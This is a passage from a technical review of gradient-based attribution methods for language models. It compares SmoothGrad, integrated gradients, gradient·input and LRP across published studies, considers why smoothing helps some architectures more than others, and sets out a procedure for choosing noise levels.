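Zhang and colleagues compared LAFA, which adds scores from similar texts, with SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on two tasks where the important words are known. In the first, BERT-base reads a text and classifies the relations it describes, such as where a person lived. The names of the people and places count as the correct words. The test sets are NYT10, with 5,000 texts and 24 relation types, and WebNLG, with 703 texts and 211 types. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct word scores higher than a randomly chosen other word.

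In the second task, DistilBERT judges the sentiment of film reviews. People rated the sentiment of individual words and phrases on a scale from 1 to 25, and a word's correct importance is the distance of its rating from the centre of the scale. Attribution quality is measured as the Pearson correlation between the attributions and these distances.

Every method ended with a sum of squares over the embedding entries. All the scores are therefore unsigned, including those for gradient·input.

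| Method | NYT10 (AUC) | WebNLG (AUC) | SST-2 sentiment (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.039 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.949 | 0.670 | 0.441 |
| Gradient·input, squared | 0.953 | 0.713 | 0.456 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.960 | 0.664 | 0.484 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.948 | 0.663 | 0.468 |
| LAFA | 0.958 | 0.724 | 0.494 |

Compared with the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad gained 0.011 on NYT10, lost 0.006 on WebNLG and gained 0.043 on sentiment. Zhang and colleagues report spreads of about 0.07 for these methods on NYT10 and 0.14 on WebNLG. If these are standard deviations over the test texts, the averages have standard errors of about 0.001 and 0.005. In that case, the gain on NYT10 is probably real but too small to matter much, and the loss on WebNLG could be due to chance.

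Ding and Koehn found no benefit from averaging norms, but they did not test averaging the gradients before squaring them, as Zhang and colleagues did. The sentiment result suggests that smoothing in this order can improve an unsigned score on a Transformer. For that task, Zhang and colleagues used 25 noisy copies, after trying 10, 25 and 50 on the first 100 test sentences, but they give no value for σ.

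Part of the gain on sentiment may come from the choice of measure. AUC depends only on how the words rank, but the Pearson correlation also depends on the gaps between scores, and squaring widens the gap between the top word and the rest. In the translation experiments, noise spread the scores more evenly over the words. If it does the same on sentiment, smoothing could raise the correlation without improving the ranking.

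LAFA has the highest correlation on sentiment, but most of its lead over the vanilla gradient comes from averaging over noise, because Zhang and colleagues built it on SmoothGrad for this task. On the first 100 test sentences, the vanilla gradient had a correlation of 0.457. Adding similar texts to it gave between 0.454 and 0.458, depending on which hidden layer the program used to find them. SmoothGrad alone raised the correlation to 0.481, and adding similar texts to it gave between 0.478 and 0.490. Zhang and colleagues state that this combination always beat SmoothGrad alone, but it did slightly worse with two of the seven layers and equally well with a third. On the entity task, LAFA used vanilla gradients instead. Adding similar texts raised the AUC on WebNLG from 0.670 to 0.724, while noise didn't help.

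Both tasks measure plausibility, since people decided which words were important. A third experiment, which came closer to measuring faithfulness, used a BERT model trained on about a million Amazon product descriptions to predict computer prices. Zhang and colleagues took 200 descriptions that the model had priced to within 1 per cent, masked the top-scoring words and measured the new error. When they masked between 5 and 50 per cent of the words, masking by LAFA's scores caused the largest errors. Methods based on Shapley values, which average over reference texts, did poorly, and the remaining methods were too close together for any to lead over a wide range. The differences on the entity and sentiment tasks therefore don't show which words a model relies on.

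### Choosing tokens to steer Llama

*GrAInS* uses attributions to steer a language model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states as it runs. The method builds the vector from 50 examples, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, such as a true and a false answer to the same question:

1. Attribute the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers to the input tokens.
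2. Replace the three tokens with the highest positive scores by a neutral baseline, and record how the hidden state at the last position changes in each layer.
3. Do the same for the three tokens with the most negative scores.
4. Find the main direction of each set of changes over all 50 examples, and subtract the negative direction from the positive one.

If the attributions identify the tokens that drive the model's preference, the steered model should give better answers. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), handling of toxic language (Toxigen) and faithfulness to a supplied text (FaithEval).

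| How the tokens were chosen | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| At random | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Vanilla gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

Even random tokens raised average accuracy by 2.7 points, so they are the right control. The vanilla gradient beat them by 2.6 points, SmoothGrad by 5.4 and integrated gradients by 6.9. SmoothGrad beat the vanilla gradient in all three tests, by 2.0 to 3.4 points, and was slightly ahead of integrated gradients on FaithEval. The results cover only one model and have no margins of error.

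Integrated gradients may have done better partly because of how the scores were aggregated. *GrAInS* sums the entries of each token's integrated gradients, which gives a signed score that includes multiplication by the embedding's difference from the baseline. Its formulas for the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad don't include this multiplication. If the program also summed the entries of those gradients, it ranked the tokens by the plain mean, which did badly when Bastings and colleagues looked for planted tokens in BERT. Gradient·input, with and without noise, would have been a fairer comparison. The difference between the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad is easier to trust because both formulas lack the multiplication.

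The noise setting is also unclear, since the SmoothGrad formula comes without values for σ or the number of samples. Integrated gradients used five steps, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended. Five steps may be enough here because the method uses only the three highest and three lowest scores.

The target mattered about as much as the type of averaging. Changing the target from the difference between two answers to the log-probability of a single answer lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 47.37 to 45.29. This 2.1-point drop is close to the 2.3-point gap between SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the same test.

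Steering accuracy is only indirect evidence about the scores, because a useful vector can come from poorly chosen tokens, as the random control shows. *GrAInS* also tests the scores more directly, on Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores strengthened the model's preference for the better answer, and removing those with the most positive scores weakened it. These results support the signs of the integrated gradients scores, but the test didn't include SmoothGrad.

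### Word positions in Transformers, Mamba and a hybrid

In the 2021 experiments, smoothing affected recurrent models and Transformers differently. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) also used more than one architecture in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*. They used five Transformers with one to seven billion parameters, along with Mamba-1.4B, which keeps a running state instead of using attention, and Zamba2-1.2B, which combines the two designs.

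Proietti and colleagues studied brain alignment, which is how well a model's hidden states predict the brain activity of people reading the same text. Eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter book in a scanner, and a linear regression predicted the recordings from the hidden states. The researchers then computed which words in a context of up to about 740 words mattered most for this prediction, and which mattered most for the model's next-word prediction.

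One study compared gradient·input, integrated gradients with 20 steps from a zero baseline, and a SmoothGrad variant that averaged integrated gradients over five noisy copies of the input, with five steps each. All three implementations came from Captum, an attribution library. The description of the noise doesn't give a value for σ. The researchers differentiated the prediction error, summed the token scores within each word, and counted as important the smallest set of words that made up a given share of the total, often 60 per cent.

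Under all three methods, the main conclusion was that the words most important for predicting brain activity were largely different from those most important for predicting the next word. However, the positions of the important words sometimes depended on smoothing.

With Llama-3.2-1B, gradient·input and integrated gradients both produced an oscillating pattern, with peaks at separate distances from the end of the text. The peaks for brain activity fell where the next-word scores dipped. The pattern disappeared with SmoothGrad, with shorter contexts, or with a different set of stories. Qwen2-1.5B, a similar Transformer, didn't show it. Proietti and colleagues conclude that the pattern came from an interaction between the model and this particular text, which raw gradients amplified.

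That conclusion is reasonable, but the pattern's disappearance under noise doesn't prove it was an error. Random fluctuations should largely cancel over the many contexts in a chapter of 5,176 words, so something systematic must have produced the peaks. Smoothing may have removed a distortion in the gradients or a real dependence on certain positions. Comparing the effect of masking words at the peaks with the effect of masking words between them would help to decide which.

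When Mamba predicted the next word, integrated gradients found important words clustered only at the end of the context. SmoothGrad also found a cluster at the beginning, as in the other models. Proietti and colleagues suggest that this early cluster is real but unstable under a single run of integrated gradients. However, gradient·input also found it without any averaging, so averaging over noise may not be why SmoothGrad did.

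The number of steps is another possible cause. With 20 steps, their formula places the first point 5 per cent of the way from the baseline to the input. With the smoothed version's five steps, the first point is at 20 per cent, and the gradient at the input makes up a fifth of the average instead of a twentieth. The smoothed version therefore gives less weight to points near the zero baseline and is closer to gradient·input. Running integrated gradients with five steps and no noise would separate the effect of the step count from that of the noise.

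Smoothing also affected a comparison the study was designed to make. For most models, integrated gradients showed that early words mattered more for predicting the next word than for predicting brain activity. With SmoothGrad, this order reversed for Falcon3-1B, Gemma-2B and Zamba2-1.2B. Researchers who report such a finding therefore need to know which method's result is more accurate.

Proietti and colleagues confirmed that replacing top-scoring words increased the next-word error far more than replacing random words, but they didn't use this test to rank the methods. Gradient·input selected almost identical words when they repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds, but they report no such check for SmoothGrad. With five noisy copies, SmoothGrad's sampling error is about 2.4 times as large as with the 30 copies that Ding and Koehn used.

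### Averaging along a path on six current models

Liu and colleagues cite SmoothGrad in *Jacobian Scopes* but don't test it. Their experiments do show what averaging along a path adds on current Transformers, because they aggregated both integrated gradients and gradient·input by taking the L2 norm of the entries, which makes both scores unsigned.

They used 1,000 passages from each of two sources. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, which requires the wider context. In the translation set, it predicts the last word of an English translation that follows the German original. They blanked the top-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. In one version of the test, they replaced the tokens' embeddings with zeros, and in the other, with the embedding of a padding token. The table gives the fall for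 gradient·input, then for integrated gradients with 20 steps, and a larger fall is better.

| Model | LAMBADA, zeros | Translation, zeros | LAMBADA, padding | Translation, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.28 → 1.19 | 1.04 → 1.04 | 1.61 → 1.36 | 1.46 → 1.27 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 1.12 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.77 | 1.02 → 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.72 → 1.71 | 1.35 → 1.36 | 2.06 → 2.06 | 2.09 → 2.08 |
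| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 → 1.39 | 1.11 → 1.12 | 1.81 → 1.80 | 1.80 → 1.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.56 → 0.69 | 1.36 → 0.87 | 0.80 → 0.81 | 1.03 → 1.02 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.70 → 1.50 | 1.17 → 1.34 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.43 → 0.42 |

Averaging along the path made almost no difference on Qwen and usually made the scores worse on LLaMA, whichever replacement the test used. With zeros, integrated gradients had a clear advantage only for Gemma-3 4B on translation. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's mixture of local and global attention may suit the method. But the advantage disappeared with padding, as did the large deficit on Gemma-3 1B, so the results on Gemma depended more on the replacement than on the method. Padding also made it hard to distinguish the methods on the 1B model, where blanking random tokens already lowered the log-probability by 0.63 on LAMBADA and 0.85 on translation.

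Liu and colleagues' results seem to contradict *GrAInS*, where integrated gradients worked best on a larger Llama model. The two studies used different targets and measures, but the discrepancy is probably also partly due to how they aggregated attributions. *GrAInS* kept the sign of the attributions, while Liu and colleagues discarded it. Keeping the sign also helped integrated gradients in Madsen and colleagues' RoBERTa tests.

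A single gradient with a better target often beat both methods. Liu and colleagues used the L2 norm to score three targets: the logit, the whole distribution and the model's confidence. In the test with zeros, the best of these was significantly better than the best competing method in 10 of 12 cases, by 0.03 to 0.16. The comparison somewhat favours their methods, because they chose the best method on each side from the same results they then tested, and had more versions of their own to choose from. Still, changing the target required only the usual single backward pass, while integrated gradients needed 20 and often did worse.

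### Changing the backward pass instead of averaging

Some recent work tries to improve gradients without averaging them. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the embeddings. Its rules replace the most non-linear parts of the network with linear approximations. The computation is much like gradient·input and takes one modified backward pass.

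In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP, a version of LRP for Transformers, to study mistakes by Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models on standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they found the first wrong token and a correct alternative, and attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits. They compared AttnLRP with an older LRP variant and an ordinary gradient on 60 mistakes by masking each method's top-scoring tokens until the model no longer chose the wrong token.

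| Method | Tokens masked, on average | Mistakes removed | Share of total score on top ten content tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% | 52% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% | 51% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% | 44% |

In one example, the prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style with no commas, but the model wrote a comma. The ordinary gradient gave high scores to "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both LRP methods gave them to "not allowed" and "commas".

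The comparison leaves out SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, so it can't show whether averaging would have closed the gap. Part of the gap may come from the sign of the scores. Tan and colleagues describe the ordinary gradient method as using gradient norms, which don't distinguish tokens that support the mistake from tokens that oppose it. Masking an opposing token makes the mistake more likely, so an unsigned score may need more masks even if it measures influence accurately. Testing gradient·input, which is signed, would show how much of the gap comes from the LRP rules.

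A practical reason to prefer one altered pass is that it takes less compute. Prompts from the GAIA2 benchmark averaged 12,374 tokens, so SmoothGrad with 30 copies would have to process about 371,000 tokens, forwards and backwards, to explain a single word.

Contrastive targets were usable for only 17 to 41 per cent of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark. Tan and colleagues accepted an alternative token only if substituting it put the model back on a correct course, and the pairs also had to pass other checks. The choice among plausible alternatives mattered less. In 12 cases where they tried three other pairs, an average of 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same.

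### Architecture, aggregation and smoothing together

None of these five studies repeats the full comparison of architecture, aggregation scheme and smoothing on a current model. Proietti and colleagues tested the widest range of architectures, but they smoothed integrated gradients rather than single gradients and didn't measure which scores were more accurate. *GrAInS* measured the benefit of noise on an eight-billion-parameter model, but it tested only one Transformer and didn't vary the aggregation scheme. Zhang and colleagues used only unsigned scores, and their models were no larger than BERT.

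The evidence that noise helps gradient·input much more than it helps a norm therefore still comes mainly from the translation models of 2019 and the language models of 2021. Testing this on current models would take little extra computation, because both scores can be calculated from the same noisy gradients. Mamba would be useful to include because its running state makes it the closest of these newer models to the LSTM and QRNN, on which smoothing made the scores less consistent.

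## Why the benefit depends on the architecture

No study has established why smoothing helps some architectures more than others. The researchers who found the differences suggested that strong non-linearity in Transformers and vanishing gradients in recurrent networks might be causes. Normalisation layers, saturated gates, and noise that builds up over a text are also possible causes, given how the networks are designed. The published results only partly fit each of these explanations.

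### Strong non-linearity

Ding and colleagues concluded from their alignment results that a Transformer is highly non-linear almost everywhere, so its gradient at one point is nearly always a poor guide to its wider behaviour. If so, the Transformer should gain most from sampling gradients at nearby points, as it did in translation. Smoothing lowered the AER of gradient·input by 38 to 59 points on the Transformers, compared with at most 17 on the LSTMs and 5 on the convolutional models.

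The spread of the scores offers some indirect support for Ding and colleagues' explanation. When σ rose from 0 to 0.05, the entropy of the German–English scores rose by 0.72 on the Transformer, 0.39 on the LSTM and 0.12 on the convolutional model. The weakest noise therefore changed the Transformer's scores most, as we would expect if its gradient varied over shorter distances. But each model learned its own embeddings, and the study doesn't report their lengths, so the same σ may have disturbed one model more than another. The explanation remains a conjecture because Ding and colleagues didn't measure curvature, for instance by checking how quickly the gradient turns as an embedding moves.

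The language-model tests fit this explanation less well. On every dataset, smoothing raised the pass rate of gradient·input more for the LSTM (by 33 to 65 points) than for the Transformer (by 17 to 29 points). The Transformer started from higher rates and had less room to improve, but the LSTM's gradient was clearly less reliable before smoothing.

Non-linearity also leaves part of the translation results unexplained. Without smoothing, gradient·input made far more errors on the German–English Transformer than the mean absolute value of the gradient, although both methods use the same gradient. The gradient must have contained useful information that the dot product lost.

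### Normalisation

Layer normalisation, which Transformers use to keep their activations at a steady scale, could cause such a loss. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(Var + δ)

δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling x doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the output stays the same apart from the effect of δ.

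BERT adds up three embeddings for each token, one for the word, one for its position and one for the text segment it belongs to, and normalises the sum s at once. If F is the model's output as a function of s, with the other tokens fixed, then F(ts) = F(s) for every positive number t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives

∇F(s) · s = 0

This is a case of Euler's identity for homogeneous functions. The gradient·input of the summed embedding is therefore zero for every token, however much the token matters. For example, the function x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) equals 0.6 at the point (3, 4), and its gradient there is (0.128, −0.096). The dot product of the gradient and the input is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, but the gradient's L2 norm is 0.16, so a score based on the norm is still nonzero.

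Multiplying the gradient by the word embedding alone gives a non-zero score. But the scores for the word, position and segment embeddings must add up to zero, so the word's score is just the negative of the other two combined.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved that passing back through layer normalization multiplies the total gradient·input by δ/(Var + δ), where Var is the variance of the layer's input and δ is the small constant added to it. With δ = 0.00001 and a 512-entry embedding of norm 1, about 0.5 per cent of the total remains.

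Noise breaks the cancellation. At a noisy point the identity applies to s + ε, so

∇F(s + ε) · s = −∇F(s + ε) · ε

The left-hand side is the score computed with the clean embedding, and it is generally not zero. Multiplying by the noisy embedding instead gives exactly zero in every sample. By the earlier formula for the difference between the two forms, the average clean score on such a model is −σ² E[ΔF(s + ε)], which depends only on curvature.

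That curvature can still be informative. Take the model F = u · s/‖s‖, where u is a fixed vector. When s has a large number of entries d, the length of s + ε is close to √(‖s‖² + σ²d) in every sample. Strong noise therefore makes the denominator nearly constant and the average of F over the noise nearly linear in s. Gradient·input, applied to this average, then recovers about σ²d/(‖s‖² + σ²d) of its value. For an embedding with 512 entries and length 1, this fraction is 5 per cent at σ = 0.01, 56 per cent at σ = 0.05 and 92 per cent at σ = 0.15.

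Integrated gradients also breaks the cancellation if the path changes the direction of s, as it does when it starts from a mask token or when the word embedding grows from zero while the position embedding stays fixed. A straight path from zero to s changes only its length, so every gradient along it still gives zero. The constant δ concentrates the change in output at the start of that path, where a sum over equally spaced points can miss it.

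Several results on BERT and its relatives look like this kind of cancellation. Gradient·input often did badly while unsigned scores from the same gradients did well. On RoBERTa, averaging along a path took the signed score from worse than chance to better than the unsigned one. But gradient·input also failed on GPT-2, where it found the subject no more often than random scores did, and the identity doesn't hold exactly there because GPT-2 normalises a copy of each vector and keeps the original in a residual connection. The identity isn't exact for the standard translation Transformer either, because it mixes the tokens in an attention layer before its first normalisation. Nobody has shown that normalisation caused the results of 2019 or 2021.

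Ali and colleagues came closest to a causal test. They treated the denominator as a constant during the backward pass and recomputed gradient·input. Separately, they did the same with the attention weights, which also depend on the input and distort the total. They tested both changes on seven text-classification datasets by starting from a text of placeholders, restoring the highest-scoring words first, and averaging the probability of the correct class along the way.

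Fixing the normalisation raised this figure on all seven datasets, by 0.015 to 0.083. Fixing the attention weights changed it by between −0.009 and 0.025. Normalisation therefore distorts gradient·input on Transformers more than attention does. On SST-2, however, unmodified gradient·input scored 0.847, compared with 0.664 for random scores and 0.907 with normalisation fixed, so the cancellation there was far from complete. Ali and colleagues didn't test SmoothGrad, so their results don't show whether averaging over noise corrects the same distortion.

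### Fading gradients

Ding and Koehn suspected that gradients weaken as they pass back through a recurrent network. They pointed to the long CoNLL passages, where the Transformer had its largest lead in pass rate even though all three models predicted the expected gender in 71 to 76 per cent of cases. In a QRNN whose forget gates all equal 0.9, for example, less than a billionth of an early word's candidate remains after 200 more words.

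A faded gradient may still be accurate, because the same gates that shrink it also shrink the word's real influence on the later memory. Fading alone wouldn't cause a failure on the agreement test, since a cue with a small positive score still ranks above an attractor with a negative one. The test fails only if a score has the wrong sign or an error is large enough to outweigh the cue's small score.

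The norm scores show signs of shrinking with distance. In CoNLL, the nearest person mentioned is always an attractor, so such scores should pass few expected cases and many alternative ones. The table gives the norm's pass rates before and after smoothing.

| Model | Expected cases | Alternative cases |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.393 → 0.234 | 0.639 → 0.829 |
| QRNN | 0.309 → 0.230 | 0.716 → 0.811 |
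| Transformer | 0.511 → 0.538 | 0.493 → 0.500 |

Both recurrent models, but not the Transformer, favoured nearby mentions. Smoothing strengthened this preference, so it doesn't restore a gradient that has faded with distance. Yet on the same passages it raised the LSTM's pass rate with gradient·input from 0.288 to 0.799, so it must have corrected some other problem, most likely wrong signs.

Recurrence alone doesn't make gradient·input unreliable. Arras, Osman and colleagues (*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, 2019) trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, to add two numbers in a longer sequence. Each input vector had two entries, with the numbers to add in the first and all the others in the second. On test sequences of 13 or 14 steps, gradient·input correlated perfectly with the two numbers and assigned almost no relevance to the other steps. The squared gradient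 norm performed so poorly that Arras and colleagues left it out of their results. This is the easy case, because a network that adds accurately has to behave almost linearly, and the sequences are short compared with a CoNLL passage.

### Saturated gates

An LSTM computes its gates with a sigmoid and its new content with tanh, both of which flatten for large inputs. A gate or unit in this flat range passes back almost no gradient, even when the word that put it there determined the model's output.

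Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, isolated this effect by setting the weights of LSTMs by hand, so that he knew how each network worked. One network reads a string of letters and decides whether it contains certain pairs in order, such as an "a" with a "b" anywhere after it. Its memory counts letters and completed pairs. Each counting step has size tanh(u), where u is a parameter, and larger values of u push tanh further into its flat region. Its slope is 0.63 at u = 0.7 but less than a millionth at u = 8.

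For the string "accb", gradient·input gave every letter a score of zero at u = 8, while integrated gradients still gave non-zero scores at u = 64. The network's classifications were the same throughout. At a mild setting of u, Hao also deleted the highest-scoring letters until no target pair remained. On average, this meant deleting 47.5 per cent of the string with integrated gradients, 65.7 per cent with gradient·input and 96.1 per cent with random scores. The best possible figure was 42.7 per cent.

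Averaging along a path didn't always help. A second network for the same task steps through a fixed set of states instead of counting. In that network, integrated gradients deleted 94.9 per cent, barely better than chance. In a third network, which matches brackets, all the gradient methods gave only zeros. That network switches so abruptly that points along a path probably miss the switch.

If saturation were the main problem in trained recurrent models, integrated gradients should work better than SmoothGrad, because SmoothGrad's noise often fails to reach the sloped region. The QRNN results fit this prediction, since integrated gradients had higher pass rates on three of the four datasets. The LSTM results fit it only partly. Integrated gradients gave more consistent scores in most comparisons, but SmoothGrad had higher pass rates on three datasets. Hao didn't test SmoothGrad, and Ding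 and Koehn didn't report how saturated their models' gates were.

### Noise at every word

SmoothGrad adds noise to every word's embedding at once. In a recurrent network, information from an early word therefore passes through a noisy update at every later word, whereas a Transformer can access the early word directly through attention.

Within one QRNN layer, an early word's gradient contains the product of all the forget gates after it. If the noise shifts each gate independently by about 10 per cent, the logarithm of the product shifts by about 0.1√k over k words. Over 10 words that is 0.32, or a factor of about 1.4. Over 400 words it is 2, or a factor of about seven in either direction, and a few of the 30 noisy copies could dominate the average. This would account for the QRNN's near-zero model consistency on CoNLL, but the 10 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has measured how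 much the gates move.

The LSTM also has forget gates, so this mechanism can explain why the QRNN did worse only if the two respond differently to noise. They may, because a gate in the QRNN's first layer depends only on a few neighbouring embeddings, all of them noisy. An LSTM's gate also depends on the network's previous state, which summarises everything before it. A trained LSTM may use that state to compensate for one strange word, but the same feedback could also carry an error forward.

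Noise building up in the memory would favour the QRNN. It weights its old memory by fₜ and its new candidate by 1 − fₜ. These weights add up to one, so it tends to average noise away. An LSTM with separate forget and input gates, both near 1, adds up the noise from every word. After 400 words, the total would typically be 20 times the noise from one word.

Training may explain the difference between the two models as much as design does. Ding and Koehn trained the LSTM for 50 passes over the data and the QRNN for 14. They also used dropout, which sets random parts of a network to zero during training, differently in each model. They dropped 20 per cent of the LSTM's recurrent weights but none of the QRNN's, and 1 per cent of the LSTM's input values but 10 per cent of the QRNN's. Noise in training can make a model's gradients smoother, so these settings could have contributed to the difference.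 The distilled QRNN's much better scores also suggest that the design isn't the only cause.

### Depth, model quality and noise settings

The three language models differ in depth and quality as well as architecture. Quality alone can't explain the results, because the QRNN predicts text better than the LSTM, but its scores were less consistent under both averaging methods in most tests.

Depth could affect how many noisy copies SmoothGrad needs. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, apply a general result, Hoeffding's inequality, to averaged attributions. If single scores lie within a range R, then keeping the error of the average below t with probability 1 − p takes at most

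n = R² ln(2/p) / (2t²)

samples. Doubling the range therefore quadruples the number. With 30 samples and 95 per cent confidence, the formula guarantees an error of no more than a quarter of the range, although the actual error is often far smaller. For gradients, the upper limit on R grows with the product of the layers' weight norms, and Binder and colleagues cite measurements in which gradients became noisier with depth. Their analysis doesn't cover attention or recurrence. If it carried over, the 16-layer Transformer should have suffered most from using only 30 samples, but its smoothed scores were the most consistent of the three.

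The shared noise rule is harder to dismiss. It ties σ to each model's own embedding table, so the three models received different amounts of noise. Even at an equal σ, the norm of each word's noise vector would be about 1.6 times as large in the Transformer, because its embeddings have 1,024 entries and those of the recurrent models have 400. The 2019 study instead used one σ, tuned on a Transformer, for every model. Either choice could have placed one architecture near its best setting and another far from it.

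### An experiment to separate the causes

To compare the architectures fairly, researchers would train an LSTM, a QRNN and a Transformer with the same number of layers on the same text, stopping each at the same perplexity. They would train each architecture several times, because differences between single models could be due to chance. For every model, they would try a range of noise levels, set relative to the typical embedding norm, and add samples until two independent averages agreed. They would compute gradient·input and the norm of the averaged gradient from the same samples, then compare both with the effect of replacing each word with a similar one.

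With those conditions equal, each explanation predicts the result of a specific change or measurement:

| Explanation | Change or measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linearity | Measure how quickly the gradient turns as the embeddings move | Models whose gradients turn fastest gain most from smoothing |
| Normalisation | Treat the denominators as constants in the backward pass | Smoothing adds much less than before |
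| Fading gradients | Group the cases by the cue's distance from the prediction | Recurrent models' scores get worse with distance, and the Transformer's don't |
| Saturated gates | Record the slopes of the gates and tanh units for each text | Integrated gradients helps most where the slopes are smallest |
| Accumulated noise | Add noise to one word at a time and keep the others clean | Recurrent models' scores become more consistent |

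The role of normalisation can also be tested in reverse, by adding a normalisation layer directly after an LSTM's embeddings and changing nothing else. This should reduce the LSTM's gradient·input to almost zero and make it depend on smoothing.

Most of the table requires no new training. Researchers could hold the denominators constant, or add noise to only one word, on any model whose weights they have. Adding noise to one word at a time requires a separate set of noisy copies for each word, but only the cues and attractors matter in the agreement tests, so Syneval and Winobias require two sets per sentence.

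## How to decide whether to smooth on a new model

Published results can't predict whether smoothing will help on a new model, so researchers have to test it on the model they want to explain, as Ding and Koehn advise. The procedure below starts with quick checks that can rule out a noise level, then tests accuracy. It needs one set of texts for choosing the settings and another for the final comparison.

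### 1. Choose the target and the kind of score

A signed score such as gradient·input is suited to explaining why the model gave its answer, and a norm to finding the word whose replacement would most affect that answer. It is best to choose between them before looking at results, because some tests favour one kind of score whatever the question. The next step is to choose the target. A contrast between two words is best when there is an obvious alternative, and the log-probability works otherwise.

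If you save each word's averaged gradient vector as well as its score, you can get either the L2 norm or the signed sum from the same run. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) used both in *XU-RS*, which measured how much each token of a medical question contributed to the uncertainty of classifiers built on two language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They ranked the tokens by the L2 norm and checked the arithmetic with the signed sum.

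### 2. Run the three methods side by side

To decide whether to smooth, you can compute the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients for the same target and texts, with dropout switched off. Thirty noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 100 path steps for integrated gradients are a reasonable start, but large models may need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compared settings from 100 to 1,500 steps. Integrated gradients stabilized at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but were less stable for the Qwen model, so the paper used 1,000 steps for it.

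If all three methods rank the words almost identically, averaging adds little and the vanilla gradient is enough. But attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They advise checking that the methods explain the same output in the same units, then comparing their baselines, and then rerunning each method with a larger budget. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement between the methods.

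### 3. Sweep the noise level

Measure the median length L of the word embeddings at the point where the program adds the noise. Then try a range of values for σ/L, such as 0.005 to 0.2. The total length of the noise, relative to the embedding, is (σ/L)√d, so it also depends on the number of embedding entries d:

| σ/L | Noise length ÷ embedding length, d = 512 | Noise length ÷ embedding length, d = 4,096 |
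|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 13 |

A noise fraction that worked on a small model may be too large for a wide one. It helps to find a range of neighbouring noise levels that give similar rankings. If the ranking looks good at one level but changes at the levels on either side, the good result may be luck. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found SmoothGrad highly sensitive to the noise level σ on image classifiers, so a default from another study isn't a safe substitute for testing several levels.

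### 4. Check that noisy inputs keep the prediction

At each noise level, it helps to record how often the model still predicts the target word and how far the word's log-probability falls. If most noisy copies lead to a different prediction, their average gradient mainly describes inputs on which the model behaves differently than it does on the original.

*NoiseGrad* (2021) adds noise to an image classifier's weights instead of its input. As a rule of thumb, it recommends the noise level at which accuracy drops by about 5 per cent in relative terms. The quality of the explanations rose up to that level and then fell. The equivalent for text is the σ at which the model's accuracy on the tuning texts drops by the same proportion. This is only a starting point, since the evidence comes from images and noisy weights.

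This check sets only an upper limit on σ, because very weak noise changes almost nothing and always passes. The check can also be too strict when two words are nearly tied, since harmless noise can change which one ranks first. In that case, the log-probability is a better measure.

### 5. Compare two halves of the samples

Split the 30 noisy copies into two sets of 15, average each set separately, and correlate the two lists of signed word scores. If the correlation is r, two complete runs of 30 copies should correlate at about

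2r / (1 + r)

If the two halves correlate at 0.9, the expected correlation between the full result and a complete rerun is about 0.95. It drops to 0.67 if the halves correlate at only 0.5, and raising it to 0.95 would then take about 285 copies.

Norms need a different check, because sampling error inflates the same words' norms in both halves, so the halves can agree even when the scores are mostly noise. The dot product of the two halves' average gradients avoids this problem:

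E[ḡ_A · ḡ_B] = ‖μ‖²

Here ḡ_A and ḡ_B are a word's average gradients in the two halves of the samples, and μ is its true mean gradient. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they add nothing to the product on average. If the product is close to zero or negative for most words, there are too few samples to rank words by gradient norm.

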